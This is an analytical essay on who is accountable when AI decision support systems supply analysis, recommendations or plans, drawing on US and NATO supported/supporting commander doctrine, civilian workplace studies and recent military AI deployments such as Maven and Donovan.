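# Accountability for decisions when AI supplies the analysis or the plan

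## The parties to an AI-assisted decision

A decision support system is software that gives people analysis, recommendations or draft plans but does not carry out the decision. Armed forces have used such software for decades. Older systems follow fixed rules. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning here programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They can combine satellite images, reports and maps, and some draft whole plans. A person, the decision-maker, still has the authority to approve or reject the action. But other people and organisations have already shaped the decision by the time it reaches that person, and if it goes wrong, it may be unclear who should answer for what.

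### Authority, responsibility, accountability and liability

Suppose a head teacher approves a school trip and asks a colleague to arrange the coach. The head has authority, the right to approve the trip or call it off. The colleague has responsibility for the coach, the duty to see that the task is properly done. The head also has accountability, which means having to explain to the parents what happened and face the consequences if the coach never turns up. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment for harm. For example, if the coach crashes because the company that runs it neglected the brakes, the company may owe the injured children compensation.

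A person can delegate authority without giving up accountability. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the US Army's manual on command, allows commanders to delegate authority to subordinates and staff, but the commanders remain accountable to their own superiors for the mission, their soldiers' lives and the Army's resources. The manual also describes the commander alone as "responsible" for whatever the command does or fails to do, a wider use of the word than the one above. Such shifts in meaning are common. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of the intergovernmental body's guidance on AI, warns that accountability, responsibility and liability are closely related but different, and that their meanings vary between cultures and languages. An assurance that "humans remain responsible" for an AI-assisted decision could therefore mean several things.

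### From raw data to approval

Suppose a headquarters has to get a supply column across a river by nightfall and uses AI to choose the crossing. The system needs to know which bridges are standing and how much weight each can bear. An engineers' office keeps that record, which makes it the data owner, the organisation that must keep the information fed to the AI correct and current. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a close match, the *information owner*, an official with authority over specified information who must set the controls on how people collect, process and share it. If a flood weakens a bridge and nobody updates the record, every later step relies on false information.

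The supplier is the company that builds the AI model or fits it into a working system. Its engineers made choices long before this decision, such as how the program scores a river crossing and whether the screen shows the age of the bridge record. There may be several suppliers. The US government owns the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders, but the company Palantir develops it, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO's version can run models from other companies, including France's Mistral AI and the American firm Meta (NATO, 2026). A wrong answer could then come from the model, from the way Palantir connected it, or from both.

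Somebody also has to approve the system for use. NIST's glossary entry *authorizing official* defines this person as an official with the authority to formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. At NATO, the alliance's communications agency confirmed that Maven met the operational command's requirements, and a separate security accreditation board cleared it to run on the classified network. In the United States, such approvals can take up to 18 months, a delay that the Pentagon is reviewing, according to *Cameron Stanley*, an ExecutiveGov trade-press report on the department's chief AI officer. This kind of approval covers the system in general and doesn't guarantee that a particular answer, such as tonight's answer about the bridge, is right.

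An analyst then operates the system. The analyst types the question, draws the search area, enters the deadline and the weight of the trucks, and chooses which results to send to the commander, so a warning on the analyst's screen may never reach the commander. The commander is the decision-maker here and approves or rejects the crossing. Specialists use the term "human in the loop" when nothing happens until a person approves.

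In practice the parties overlap. War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* describes a two-week trial at Nellis Air Force Base in 2025 in which a single vendor did much of the data owner's work. It put the data into a common format, cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material before its software worked on the problem. The parties also change. According to tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, a Croatian report based on Reuters, a Pentagon order of March 2026 moved oversight of Maven from the agency that handles mapping and imagery intelligence to the department's AI office within 30 days, and gave future contracts with Palantir to the Army. Anyone who investigates a failure therefore has to establish which office held which duty at the time.

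### Analysis, recommendation and plan

Blanchard and Bruun (2025) sort the outputs of AI decision support systems by function in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. A system may describe a situation, forecast how it will develop, recommend an action, or do any combination of these. Analysis consists of description and forecast. A plan goes further than a recommendation because it also specifies the steps and their order.

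| Output | Question | At the river | What the decision-maker has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | What is the case? | The north bridge will bear the trucks until midnight | Whether this is true, and then everything about what to do |
| Recommendation | What should we do? | Cross by the north bridge | Whether the facts hold, what the other options were, and whether the risk is worth taking |
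| Plan | How, and in what order? | Fuel crosses at 18:00, ammunition follows, engineers wait on the far bank | The same for each step, and whether the steps fit together |

With each row down the table, the decision-maker has less to choose and more to check. A commander who receives only analysis has to weigh speed against danger to the drivers. With a recommendation, somebody has already decided how much risk to accept for each hour saved, either in the design or in the settings. A plan contains dozens of smaller choices of the same sort, and the commander who signs it approves all of them, including any that nobody in the headquarters noticed.

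In the Nellis trial, the AI took less than a minute to produce courses of action (the military term for candidate plans), and assessors rated 97 percent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were rated viable. Those figures come from carefully prepared data, and experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the options unworkable. War on the Rocks concludes that the officer's job moves from building the analysis to questioning it. This is harder than it sounds, because people who built a plan usually know where it is weak, whereas a reviewer has to find out, often in a hurry and while resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

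### How AI shapes a decision before anyone approves it

An essay published by E-International Relations (2022) argues that a decision is the output of a process, rather than the moment when the commander approves it, and that changing the inputs changes the result. On this view, the commander can still reject the result but can do little else.

The essay's military example is the decision point, a US Army term for a point in an operation at which the commander or staff expect to make a key decision. Planners set these points in advance and usually list the courses of action available at each one and the events that would call for them. During the operation, the staff compare incoming reports with the list. If AI does the comparing, its output affects when the commander believes a decision is due and which prepared option seems to fit.

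Blanchard and Bruun find a similar influence in targeting, where software that ranks targets affects which ones the user sees and focuses on. Some choices come even earlier, because people may have to decide on general types of target while designing the system. At the river, the analyst's screen might show only the best three of nine crossings. The commander can reject all three but is unlikely to ask about the other six.

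One objection is that a decision support system does harm only indirectly, since a person has to accept a false output and act on it, and so has a chance to stop the error. Palantir gives this answer to critics of Maven. As tportal reports, the company says that the software makes no decisions about lethal force and that people remain responsible for choosing and approving targets. This is a fair description of who has authority, but it leaves open what the engineers' office owed the commander when it kept the bridge record, and what the supplier owed the analyst when it designed the ranking. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens the human role, and they see many cases in which it appears to weaken it.

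### Three arrangements in civilian workplaces

In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) study how authority and accountability become separated in daily work. They interviewed 16 workers in the United States: six physicians, five bank employees, and five people whose work involved scheduling, hiring, marketing or supply chains. All had used a decision support system regularly for at least three months. Each interview took place at the person's workplace, lasted about an hour and a half, and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers sorted the transcripts into 102 recurring themes, and a second person independently labeled part of the material, with high agreement. They then compared the cases by who issued the decision, who could contest it, who had to explain it and who bore the consequences.

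They found three arrangements. In the first, which they call the assistant, AI supports a decision that the worker makes. The physicians worked this way. Software flagged possible bleeds on a scan or suggested diagnoses, and the physician made the final decision and was accountable for it.

The second is the arbiter, where AI makes the decision and the worker has to explain it. Automated systems approved or refused loans, and bank staff passed the result on to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one banker said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one refused, and could not explain the difference to them. Other bankers knew of bankruptcies that followed a natural disaster or a medical insurance problem, but had few ways to enter such facts into the system or change the outcome.

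In the third arrangement, called the manager, AI directs the work. Scheduling software assigned restaurant crews to stations, and someone came in to check that they complied. This group also included a recruiting director and a marketing manager whose software only made recommendations, as the physicians' software did. Lee and colleagues grouped these two cases with the scheduling software because the organisation expected people to follow the output and justify any departure from it. The director said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." For the physicians, overriding the software was an ordinary part of the job.

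The researchers call the underlying problem accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers remain accountable for outcomes after some or all of the authority has passed to the AI. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is. The evidence for each arrangement also came mostly from one field, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the arrangement from the effect of working in a bank or a hospital. They did not interview the people who chose or designed the systems. Their test for the third arrangement does seem to apply in other settings. If an officer has to defend departing from the AI's output but not following it, the AI is closer to a manager, even if headquarters calls it an assistant.

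### Present use, and dependence

Military use widened quickly in 2026. Terrill reports that the US Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including reserves, in October, and that US defence officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury. Everyone in NATO's Allied Command Operations now has access to the alliance's version (Forces News, *Melting the frozen middle*), and Poland has signed a contract for Maven too (Adamowski 2026, *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). The French Army has built its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier (Ruitenberg 2026, *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*). In July the US Army took an experimental planning tool, COA-GPT, to a large exercise in California. Its designers want to cut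 planning from days or hours to seconds (DVIDS, *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*). Much of the use is more routine than targeting, and Maven also handles logistics, supply chains and budget data. In civilian work, employers and professionals use comparable systems for loans, shifts, job applications and medical diagnosis.

A headquarters that uses AI to save time may eventually lose the ability to do the work itself. At NATO, about 20 operators can now handle analysis that once took some 2,000 specialists, according to bb.lv's *ИИ вместо тысяч аналитиков* (2026), a Latvian report in Russian that draws on The Times. Twenty people cannot redo the work of 2,000 by hand, and they can check only a small part of it. War on the Rocks warns that a staff out of practice at planning by hand may be unable to plan at all once the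 network is down or the data is corrupt. Its commander would still have the authority to reject the AI's plan but would have no other plan to approve.

Military leads have long depended on help from others, and joint doctrine divides the duties between supported and supporting commanders. With AI, the help comes from software that involves a supplier, a data owner and an approving body, perhaps none of them under the lead's command. The question is who answers for what when the lead cannot do the task without the AI.

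## Supported and supporting commanders in joint doctrine

An army officer leading a supply column across a river may need aircraft overhead but command none. A superior could transfer some aircraft to the column, but the officer may not know how to use them, and other units may need them an hour later. The superior can instead create a support relationship by leaving the aircraft under the air commander and ordering that commander to help. The officer with the column becomes the supported commander, who has primary responsibility for the task. The air commander becomes the supporting commander, who must help but still commands the aircraft.

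Joint doctrine, the written guidance for operations that involve more than one service, has detailed rules for the relationship between supported and supporting commanders. The main American text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Doctrine for the Armed Forces of the United States* (2013, amended July 2017). Joint Staff J7's *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017), on joint task force (JTF) command and control (C2), adds what military trainers learned from headquarters that were using the rules. Prescott, a planner at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, describes the alliance's practice in *Understanding Supported/Supporting Interrelationships* (2022).

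### Setting up the relationship

A superior of both the supported and supporting commanders, called the establishing authority, has to create the relationship. In the United States, the Secretary of Defense has this role for combatant commanders, the senior officers who each run operations for a region or a function. Within a joint force, the force's commander has it for the land, sea, air and special operations commanders. In NATO, the establishing authority is usually the Supreme Allied Commander Europe.

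While analysing the mission, the establishing authority decides who has primary responsibility for each essential task. The choice can cover a whole operation, one phase or one function, though a short operation normally has one supported commander throughout. The designated commander then drafts the establishing directive, the order that sets the terms of the support, and submits it to the establishing authority. During planning, the supported and supporting commanders also work out which events should change their roles, such as the column reaching the far bank. They send their proposals to the establishing authority, who approves them and settles any disagreement.

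The table lists the main contents of a directive, with an invented example for the river.

| Item in the directive | At the river |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Get the supply column safely across |
| Desired effect | No enemy aircraft reaches the bridge during the crossing |
| Scope | Patrols over the bridge and its approach roads, with no strikes further inland |
| Forces and resources | Six fighters and one surveillance drone |
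| Time, place, level and duration | North bridge, 17:00 to 21:00, two fighters overhead at any moment |
| Relative priority | Above routine patrols, below the defence of the port |
| Supporting commander's authority to change the effort | May send the fighters to the port if it comes under attack |
| Supported commander's authority over the effort | May choose which approach the fighters watch first |

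The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not strictly require these contents. In the main chapter on command, they write that a directive normally specifies the purpose, effect and scope and "should" include the rest. In the appendix on directives, they write that it "may" include most of the remaining items. The appendix also has a longer list of optional matters, including who nominates targets, who describes the current enemy situation, who plans the collection of intelligence and who protects the forces. A superior can therefore issue a directive with little detail without breaking any rule, and the two commanders have to settle the missing points themselves.

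A directive also specifies the type of support. General support goes to a force as a whole. Direct support goes to one particular force, and the supporting unit can answer that force's requests without waiting for anyone else. In close support, the two forces act so near each other that they must integrate their movements in detail. In mutual support, units help each other against the same enemy. The fighters at the river would probably be in direct support, so that the column's commander could call them.

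### What each commander decides

Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, the supported commander has general direction of the supporting effort unless the directive limits it. This means choosing and ranking the targets or objectives, setting when the support starts and how long it lasts, and giving other instructions needed for coordination and efficiency. The supporting commander chooses the forces and their tactics, methods, procedures and communications. For example, the column's commander can ask for air cover over the north bridge at 18:00, but the air commander picks the squadron and its altitude.

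The split follows what each side is likely to know. The column's commander knows when the trucks will be most exposed, and the air commander knows which crews have slept. Trainers at the Joint Staff J7 say support gives a commander access to another commander's forces without ownership, and they consider it probably the most powerful of the American command relationships for that reason. A headquarters can draw on far more forces than it could own, and the owner can move the same aircraft elsewhere when the crossing is over.

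Other command relationships give the receiving commander more authority. Under operational control, a commander can organise the forces and assign their tasks. Tactical control is narrower, but it lets the commander direct the forces' movements in detail within the assigned task. The trainers saw some supporting commanders lend a unit under tactical control for a single objective, usually with a few staff officers who knew how to use it. During the loan, the supported commander could direct the unit's movements as well as set its priorities.

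### The duties on each side

The supported commander's first duty is to make the request clear. Supporting commanders need to know what help the task requires and what the supported commander intends to achieve, so that they can act sensibly if the plan breaks down. The trainers stress that this work continues throughout an operation, because needs and priorities change. Prescott adds a duty to know the supporting command's capabilities and limitations. A column commander who has never asked how long the fighters can stay in the air may schedule a crossing that takes longer than their fuel allows.

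Under the American manual, the supporting commander has to find out what the supported force needs, rather than wait for a perfect request, and meet those needs as far as existing capabilities and other assigned tasks allow. The commander also advises on how to use the support and on its limits, helps fit it into the wider plan, and passes the requirements on within the supporting organisation. If the air commander agrees to cover the bridge but nobody tells the squadron, the failure is on the supporting side.

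The Joint Staff J7 trainers bluntly criticize supporting commanders who hand over some forces and then lose interest. They want supporting commanders to stay involved throughout and to treat the supported commander's success as their own job. They cite as a model the air commander for US Central Command, who sent senior leaders to the task force fighting Islamic State in Iraq and Syria to check that the air effort was meeting the task force's needs. They also say few people know that a commander who operates inside another commander's area has to coordinate first, to avoid adverse effects and friendly fire. If the plan would harm the other commander's operation, the commander entering the area has to adjust it, resolve the matter with the other commander or consult the superior.

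Sometimes the supporting commander cannot provide the support needed. The air commander may have lost two fighters that morning, or may have already committed the rest to the port. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, either commander can then notify the establishing authority, who is responsible for finding a solution. Prescott says the supporting commander must report the shortfall and ask for more resources. The trainers advise a supported commander to raise the problem with the supporting commander first and go to the superior only if that fails.

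A supporting commander who knows that the fighters won't arrive and says nothing leaves the column relying on cover it won't have. If the commander reports the problem, the establishing authority has to find other aircraft, change the priorities or accept that the column will cross without cover, and will have to explain that choice if the crossing fails.

### Risk to the mission and risk to the force

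The Joint Staff J7 trainers found that headquarters divide risk in a similar way. The supported commander is responsible for risk to the mission, the chance that the task fails. The supporting commander is responsible for how the supporting forces are used and for the risk to them. At the river, the column's commander would answer for the decision to cross in daylight, and the air commander would answer for sending fighters through a storm to protect the crossing.

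The supported commander carries the risk to the mission and can therefore reject a supporting commander's concept of operations, the outline of how the supporter means to act. The trainers give two possible grounds. The local population might react badly, or the supporting force might get into trouble and need a rescue that draws in more and more troops. For example, if the air commander proposes to bomb a gun position beside a village on the column's route, the column's commander can refuse because angry villagers may block the road. The column's commander can't design the next concept, however, because tactics still belong to the air commander.

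Under tactical control, by contrast, the commander who receives the forces is normally responsible for protecting them and decides on both kinds of risk. To determine who accepted the danger to a lost aircraft, an investigator must therefore first find out whether its unit was supporting the column or under the column's tactical control.

The trainers say they observed this division in practice, and they acknowledge that both commanders pay attention to both risks. The two risks are also hard to separate. If a fighter goes down near the bridge, the force has suffered a loss it had risked, but the search for the pilot may also delay the column until morning. The trainers leave guidance on acceptable risk to the establishing authority. Without that guidance, each commander can sincerely believe that the other accepted the risk.

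### Delegating authority while keeping responsibility

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, like the Army in its own manual, let commanders delegate authority to carry out a mission but still hold them responsible for achieving it. The joint manual also treats accountability for the mission's success as part of command. An air commander who gives the river task to a squadron leader therefore still has to make sure the squadron does it, and answers to the superior if it doesn't.

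Delegation runs down a chain of command, while support runs between two chains. The column's commander has not delegated anything to the air commander, who received the task from their common superior. So each of the three has a separate responsibility that the others cannot take away. The column's commander is responsible for the crossing, the air commander for the cover, and the superior for the operation as a whole and for the arrangement between the other two. (A commander's criminal liability for crimes by subordinates, known as command responsibility, is a separate matter of law.)

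Under joint doctrine, the column's commander is accountable for the crossing even if it fails because someone else's aircraft stayed on the ground. The justification is that a supported commander can protect the mission by setting the priorities, rejecting a bad concept and appealing to the superior. This is a good justification when the commander had time to use those powers. It is weaker when the aircraft fail to appear ten minutes before the crossing, or when the commander appealed and the superior refused to help. The commander must then still explain the decision to go ahead or turn back, but explaining the missing aircraft falls mainly to others.

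Prescott writes that under mission command, NATO's philosophy of telling subordinates what to achieve and letting them decide how, commanders exercise minimum control over "subordinate and supporting commands" and retain responsibility "for their actions". It is unclear whether "commanders" here includes the supported commander. If it does, that officer answers for the actions of forces that he or she cannot command. The statement makes more sense if it refers to the superior, who can give orders to both the supported and supporting commanders.

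### The same units in different roles

The labels "supported" and "supporting" apply to each task separately, so a commander can lead one task and help with another on the same day. The Joint Staff J7 trainers illustrate this with a table of three tasks inside one joint task force. They use "battlespace owner", a common term that is not official doctrine, for the commander responsible for operations in a given area of land or sea.

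| Task | Priority | Supported commander | Supporting commanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raids on high-value targets | 1 | Special operations | Battlespace owner, air |
| Offensive operations | 2 | Battlespace owner | Special operations, air |
| Countering ballistic missiles | 3 | Air | Special operations |

The battlespace owner leads the offensive and can call on special forces and aircraft for it. When special forces raid a house in the same area, the battlespace owner has to support them, perhaps by providing a reserve force that can come to their aid or by evacuating casualties. The air commander supports both the offensive and the raid, and leads the effort against ballistic missiles with help from special forces.

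The priority column determines which task gets the aircraft when two tasks need the same ones. Raids come first, so the air commander can take fighters from the offensive to cover a raid. If the offensive then stalls, the battlespace owner still has to explain how the attack went, but the air commander followed the ranking. The commander of the joint task force ranked the tasks and should therefore explain why a raid mattered more than the offensive.

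A commander's title is therefore a poor guide to who is responsible for a failure. An air commander who sends a fighter over a valley may be responsible for the mission in one task and, for the same flight in another task, only for the aircraft. An investigator has to establish which task the flight served, which can be difficult if the fighter took off for one and diverted to another.

### American and NATO versions

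The two accounts differ on whether support gives one commander authority over the other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list support as a command authority, alongside operational and tactical control, and say the supported commander has authority to direct the supporting effort in general terms. Prescott writes that support is not a command relationship and that neither commander has authority over the other. The NATO term is "interrelationship", which Prescott explains as a relationship between equals.

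In daily work, Prescott's account differs little from American doctrine. In both, the supported commander states the intent, gives general direction, and chooses and ranks missions and targets, while the supporting commander decides how to carry them out and with which forces. Both send disputes to the superior. But if a supporting commander refuses a proper instruction on timing, American doctrine treats the refusal as disregard of authority, while Prescott treats it as a disagreement between equals, which they have to resolve together or take to the establishing authority. To reduce such disputes, Prescott wants the two commands to write down each side's requirements, coordinating instructions and contingency plans before the operation begins.

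The American trainers and Prescott also differ on who should lead. The trainers call it a proven practice to make the battlespace owner the supported commander within the area. Prescott warns against assuming that the owner of an area always leads, and would choose the headquarters best suited to the task. In one of Prescott's fictitious examples, NATO's maritime command leads because the aim is to keep sea routes open, and the task force that owns the relevant area supports it. In another, the aim is to weaken an enemy's air defences and similar systems. A task force leads because most of these are in its area, and the air command supports it.

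Prescott's article is one officer's explanation of a relationship for which NATO had no approved definition in 2022. Prescott worked from the 2019 edition of NATO's doctrine on operations, which the alliance replaced on 6 August 2025 with *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025). The new edition's list of changes includes an update to supported and supporting interrelationships.

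The American text has also been revised since 2013. Joint Force Quarterly's *Joint Doctrine Updates* lists a two-volume version, which *JFODS6*, a commercial handbook from The Lightning Press, dates to June 2020. The current Volume 1 is dated 27 August 2023 on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Home* page. The Joint Chiefs' *Joint Publications Capstone Series* page now places command and control in Volume 2, *The Joint Force*. Readers need a military access card to see the full list of joint publications. An officer drafting a directive today should check the 2013 wording against Volume 2.

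In 2013, commanders were to follow joint doctrine unless they judged that exceptional circumstances dictated otherwise. Since January 2019, the Joint Staff has described doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgement as paramount in all situations. Departing from the rules on support is therefore not proof of fault, although a commander who never reported a shortfall would still have to explain why.

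### Staff officers and intelligence agencies

Staff officers also help a commander with a task, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the staff as an extension of the commander. Its job is to support command, and any authority it has comes from the commander, who specifies how far its members can act in the commander's name. A commander can let the staff make routine decisions within the stated intent. Orders to a lower headquarters still go out in the commander's name, and staff officers at a higher headquarters have no independent authority over the staff of a lower one.

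If a staff officer recommends the north bridge and the commander agrees, the choice is the commander's. If the bridge proves too weak, the commander answers to their superior for the crossing, and the staff officer answers to the commander for the quality of the advice. Under the manual, every staff recommendation is entitled to appropriate consideration, but a staff officer who thinks the commander is wrong can only argue.

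An air commander who disagrees with the supported commander has more options than a staff officer, because the air commander commands the aircraft, decides how they fly and can take the dispute to their common superior. The air commander also answers directly to that superior for the support. This distinction will matter for AI because a system that drafts plans does work that a staff officer would otherwise do.

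A supporting commander sends liaison officers to the supported headquarters to help with planning and to learn what it needs. They speak for their command but cannot commit its forces unless their commander has authorized them to.

A river crossing may depend on an intelligence agency's photograph of the bridge. The agency has no trucks or fighters at the river, and it may not know what the photograph is for. How the agency fits into the doctrine depends on which department it belongs to. The Defense Department has its own combat support agencies, including the Defense Intelligence Agency. Joint Staff J7 trainers advise task forces to clarify the support relationship and priorities with these agencies, as they would with another command. If one of these agencies and a task force disagree, the Secretary of Defense has authority over both.

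Civilian agencies are outside this system. The trainers state that military command relationships do not apply between a task force and federal agencies when they operate together. Under the joint manual, a supported combatant commander similarly tasks supporting parts of the Defense Department but coordinates with other departments, where agreements exist. A general can therefore ask the Central Intelligence Agency for a newer photograph but cannot set its priorities, and only the President has authority over both. The support rules do not require such an agency to find out what the general needs or to report that it cannot deliver, so an agreement has to specify those duties if the general wants them.

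### Where the relationship fails

The most common problem in these accounts is that people do not know who supports whom. The Joint Staff J7 trainers often saw this confusion between a task force and other forces of the same combatant command operating in its area. Battlespace owners often felt they lacked the authority they needed over special forces, aircraft or engineers operating in their area, and the trainers warn that this can damage trust. Their paper does not count such cases, so it shows that the problem recurs but not how often it causes harm.

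The cause is partly deliberate, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff call support "somewhat vague but very flexible" by design, which lets one set of rules cover both a four-hour river crossing and a year-long campaign. Clarity therefore has to come from the directive and the people involved. Good personal relations can make up for a poor directive for a while, but whole headquarters rotate out every six, nine or twelve months, and the new commanders have to work from the same directive before they know each other well. The trainers therefore want support relationships that still work when the people change.

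Prescott writes that staffs also confuse the supported command with the main effort, the activity that a commander considers most important to success. They may set up support relationships even where a single commander already has all the forces and could simply give orders. Prescott warns that misusing the relationship delays planning and execution and can give senior leaders a wrong picture of who commands what.

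A harder problem is that the doctrine relies on a superior who hears about shortfalls and changes the priorities, and an enemy can cut those communications. NDU Press (2021), the US National Defense University's publisher, published a warning that while the United States was fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, rivals had invested in technology to neutralise the connections on which modern command depends. In a 2025 thesis, US Air Force Major Salvatore Corrado argued that the support relationship is too rigid for such conditions. According to the summary in Air University's *Command Relationships in JADO*, a supporting commander has no authority to reorder priorities between different lines of operation, the separate strands of a campaign. (JADO is joint all-domain operations, which combine land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.) Corrado would give supporting commanders that authority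 and let lower-level commanders combine forces from different domains on the spot, to avoid delays that an enemy could exploit.

Suppose the directive ranks the column above the port, and the port comes under heavy attack after the enemy has jammed the link to the superior. The air commander can see that the ranking is out of date but has no authority to change it. The 2013 manual offers a partial remedy, because a directive can allow a supporting commander to modify the effort in an emergency or when an exceptional opportunity appears. But the establishing authority has to include this permission in advance, and it covers only the support described in that directive. Corrado wants a general power to rearrange support across several efforts at once.

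That power would create a risk for the supported commander. If the air commander sends the fighters to the port while the radios are down, the column may start to cross believing the fighters are still overhead. The column's commander would still be responsible for the mission, without knowing that it had lost the support it depended on. A directive could limit the danger by naming the events that allow the fighters to leave and by forbidding the column to cross unless it can see them.

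## Whether AI can fill the supporting role

Every duty in the support relationship belongs to an officer whom a superior can question, overrule or dismiss. Suppose the commander of the supply column also gets help from an AI planning system that compares the crossings, works out the timings and drafts the movement order. That is much of what a supporting headquarters would do, but a supporting commander is also accountable for the work. When software does it, accountability may fall to someone else or to no one.

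Very little published work applies the supported and supporting roles directly to AI. The closest is *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a study of how soldiers could work with robots. In its example of a wounded soldier, the commander keeps ultimate authority over the mission while AI-enabled systems carry out parts of it within the commander's intent. The study builds on mission command, which links a superior to a subordinate, rather than on the support relationship between two commanders.

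*Agentic Warfare*, a policy paper from Scale AI, which supplies AI to the US military, calls for new doctrine and command relationships for AI agents, software that pursues a goal through many steps on its own. It proposes three grades of authority, under which an agent may advise, recommend or orchestrate. The grades define how much an agent may do, but not who is accountable if it performs badly. A comparison between an agent and a supporting commander therefore has to consider each of the commander's duties separately.

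### Understanding the intent and finding out the need

A supporting commander first has to understand what the supported commander wants to achieve. AI can already turn a stated aim into usable plans, as the Nellis trial showed. If the column's commander enters "all trucks across by nightfall, keep away from the village", the system can produce routes that satisfy both conditions. But it works from the words and data somebody gives it. The commander may also want the bridge to stay usable for refugees the next day but never type this in, whereas an air commander who sat through the planning meeting would probably know it.

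The supporting commander also has to find out what the supported force needs, even when the request is poor. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 exercise in which US Army student strategists used Donovan, a Scale AI system, while preparing a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. They left Taiwan out of their proposals, and the AI never suggested that they consider it, whereas a good supporting commander would have asked about it.

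Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI's design prevents it from reasoning about unprecedented situations. Their evidence, which they call anecdotal, is much narrower than that conclusion. Donovan was running GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that is now badly out of date, and agents have become far more capable since. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic that carries out work usually done by skilled engineers. A current system might well mention Taiwan, and a supplier could program it to question the commander before planning anything.

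An AI system could not be held accountable for failing to ask a question. The commander would be accountable for stating the intent, and the analyst for turning it into a request that the system could use. In a support relationship, a liaison officer from the air command would catch some of the omissions, but the software does not come with a liaison officer unless the contract provides one.

### Choosing the method

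An AI system's equivalent of choosing forces and tactics is choosing data and how to score the options. AI can clearly do this work, but the column's commander needs to understand a method before rejecting it. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on commanding teams of soldiers and machines, notes that a commander can ask a human colleague to show the analysis behind a result, but that the speed and complexity of AI processing make it harder to keep the humans informed.

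A system can print reasons for its choice of route. *The Agentic Database and Military Command* (Annett and Giordano, 2025) argues that even a full trace from the output back to the data is not enough, because it shows which factors counted most, but not whether the action was justified. At the river, a trace might show that speed counted twice as much as distance from the village. Only the person who chose that weighting can explain why it seemed right, and that person may be an engineer at the supplier or a member of the commander's staff who changed a setting.

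A supporting commander can also change the method during an operation. The US government does not want AI suppliers to have that freedom. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An official therefore has to approve each such change and should answer for that approval.

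Since 8 September 2026, the Pentagon has held its developers fully accountable for the security and function of code that AI writes for them, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. They must treat such code as unverified input and review it before use, and a human must approve changes to anything critical to safety or security. Developers can run the code in a test environment first, but a commander usually has less time and no way to test a plan, such as sending trucks across a bridge, before carrying it out.

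### Reporting a shortfall

An air commander who cannot provide cover can tell the establishing authority. Software can do part of this by warning that a record is old or that no route meets the deadline, but only if its designers anticipated the problem. It can also miss a problem. In another game, at the US Army War College in July 2025, Donovan recommended a plan that ignored limits on resources. The plan looked sound, and according to Wilcox and Metcalf, the players did not notice the flaw until thirty minutes into the game.

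Somebody also has to act on a warning. It normally appears on an analyst's screen, and the analyst may have no right to contact the commander's superior. Designers could make the system send it to the higher headquarters automatically, but an officer there would still have to read it and respond. Other shortfalls never appear on a screen. For example, the engineers' office may know that it has stopped inspecting bridges, and the supplier may have learned from another customer that the system misreads flood damage.

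It is uncertain whether anyone will watch for such faults once a system is in use, and without monitoring nobody can report that it has got worse. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey does not show how common the problem is, because the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects and some of the ten were at an early stage.

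### Carrying the risk and answering for the result

The usual split between risk to the mission and risk to the supporting force does not work with an AI planner, because the planner has no force of its own. *Meaningful Human Command* says that commanders can allocate risk to non-human agents, for example to save a life. A commander who does this accepts that a machine may be lost, but does not make the machine responsible for anything. When AI drafts the plan for the crossing, the people in danger are the column's own drivers, so the column's commander is responsible for both risks.

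Using an AI planning system in the supporting role removes a check on reckless plans. An air commander with crews to protect has a reason to object to one, but the system's supplier has none of its own people at risk. The official who approved the system accepted only the general risk that it would sometimes be wrong.

After a failure, a superior can question the air commander and impose a reprimand or worse. With an AI system, headquarters can collect the records, switch it off or have the supplier retrain it. These steps may prevent another failure, but they penalize nobody, because software has no career, money or liberty to lose. According to *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026), an audit of research on teams of humans and AI, records can support accountability only when they cross a boundary of authority, for example from an operator to an inspector, and someone can question,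 correct or justify the action. Even if an AI system produces the log, a person has to explain it.

### AI as equipment

The simplest way to fit AI into the chain of command is to treat it like a truck or a radio, so that the commander who uses it is responsible for everything that follows. This is broadly the Pentagon's position in 2026. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report by Lyngaas, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators that spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for the lawful use of any AI tool. How the operator and the commanders share that responsibility remained unclear.

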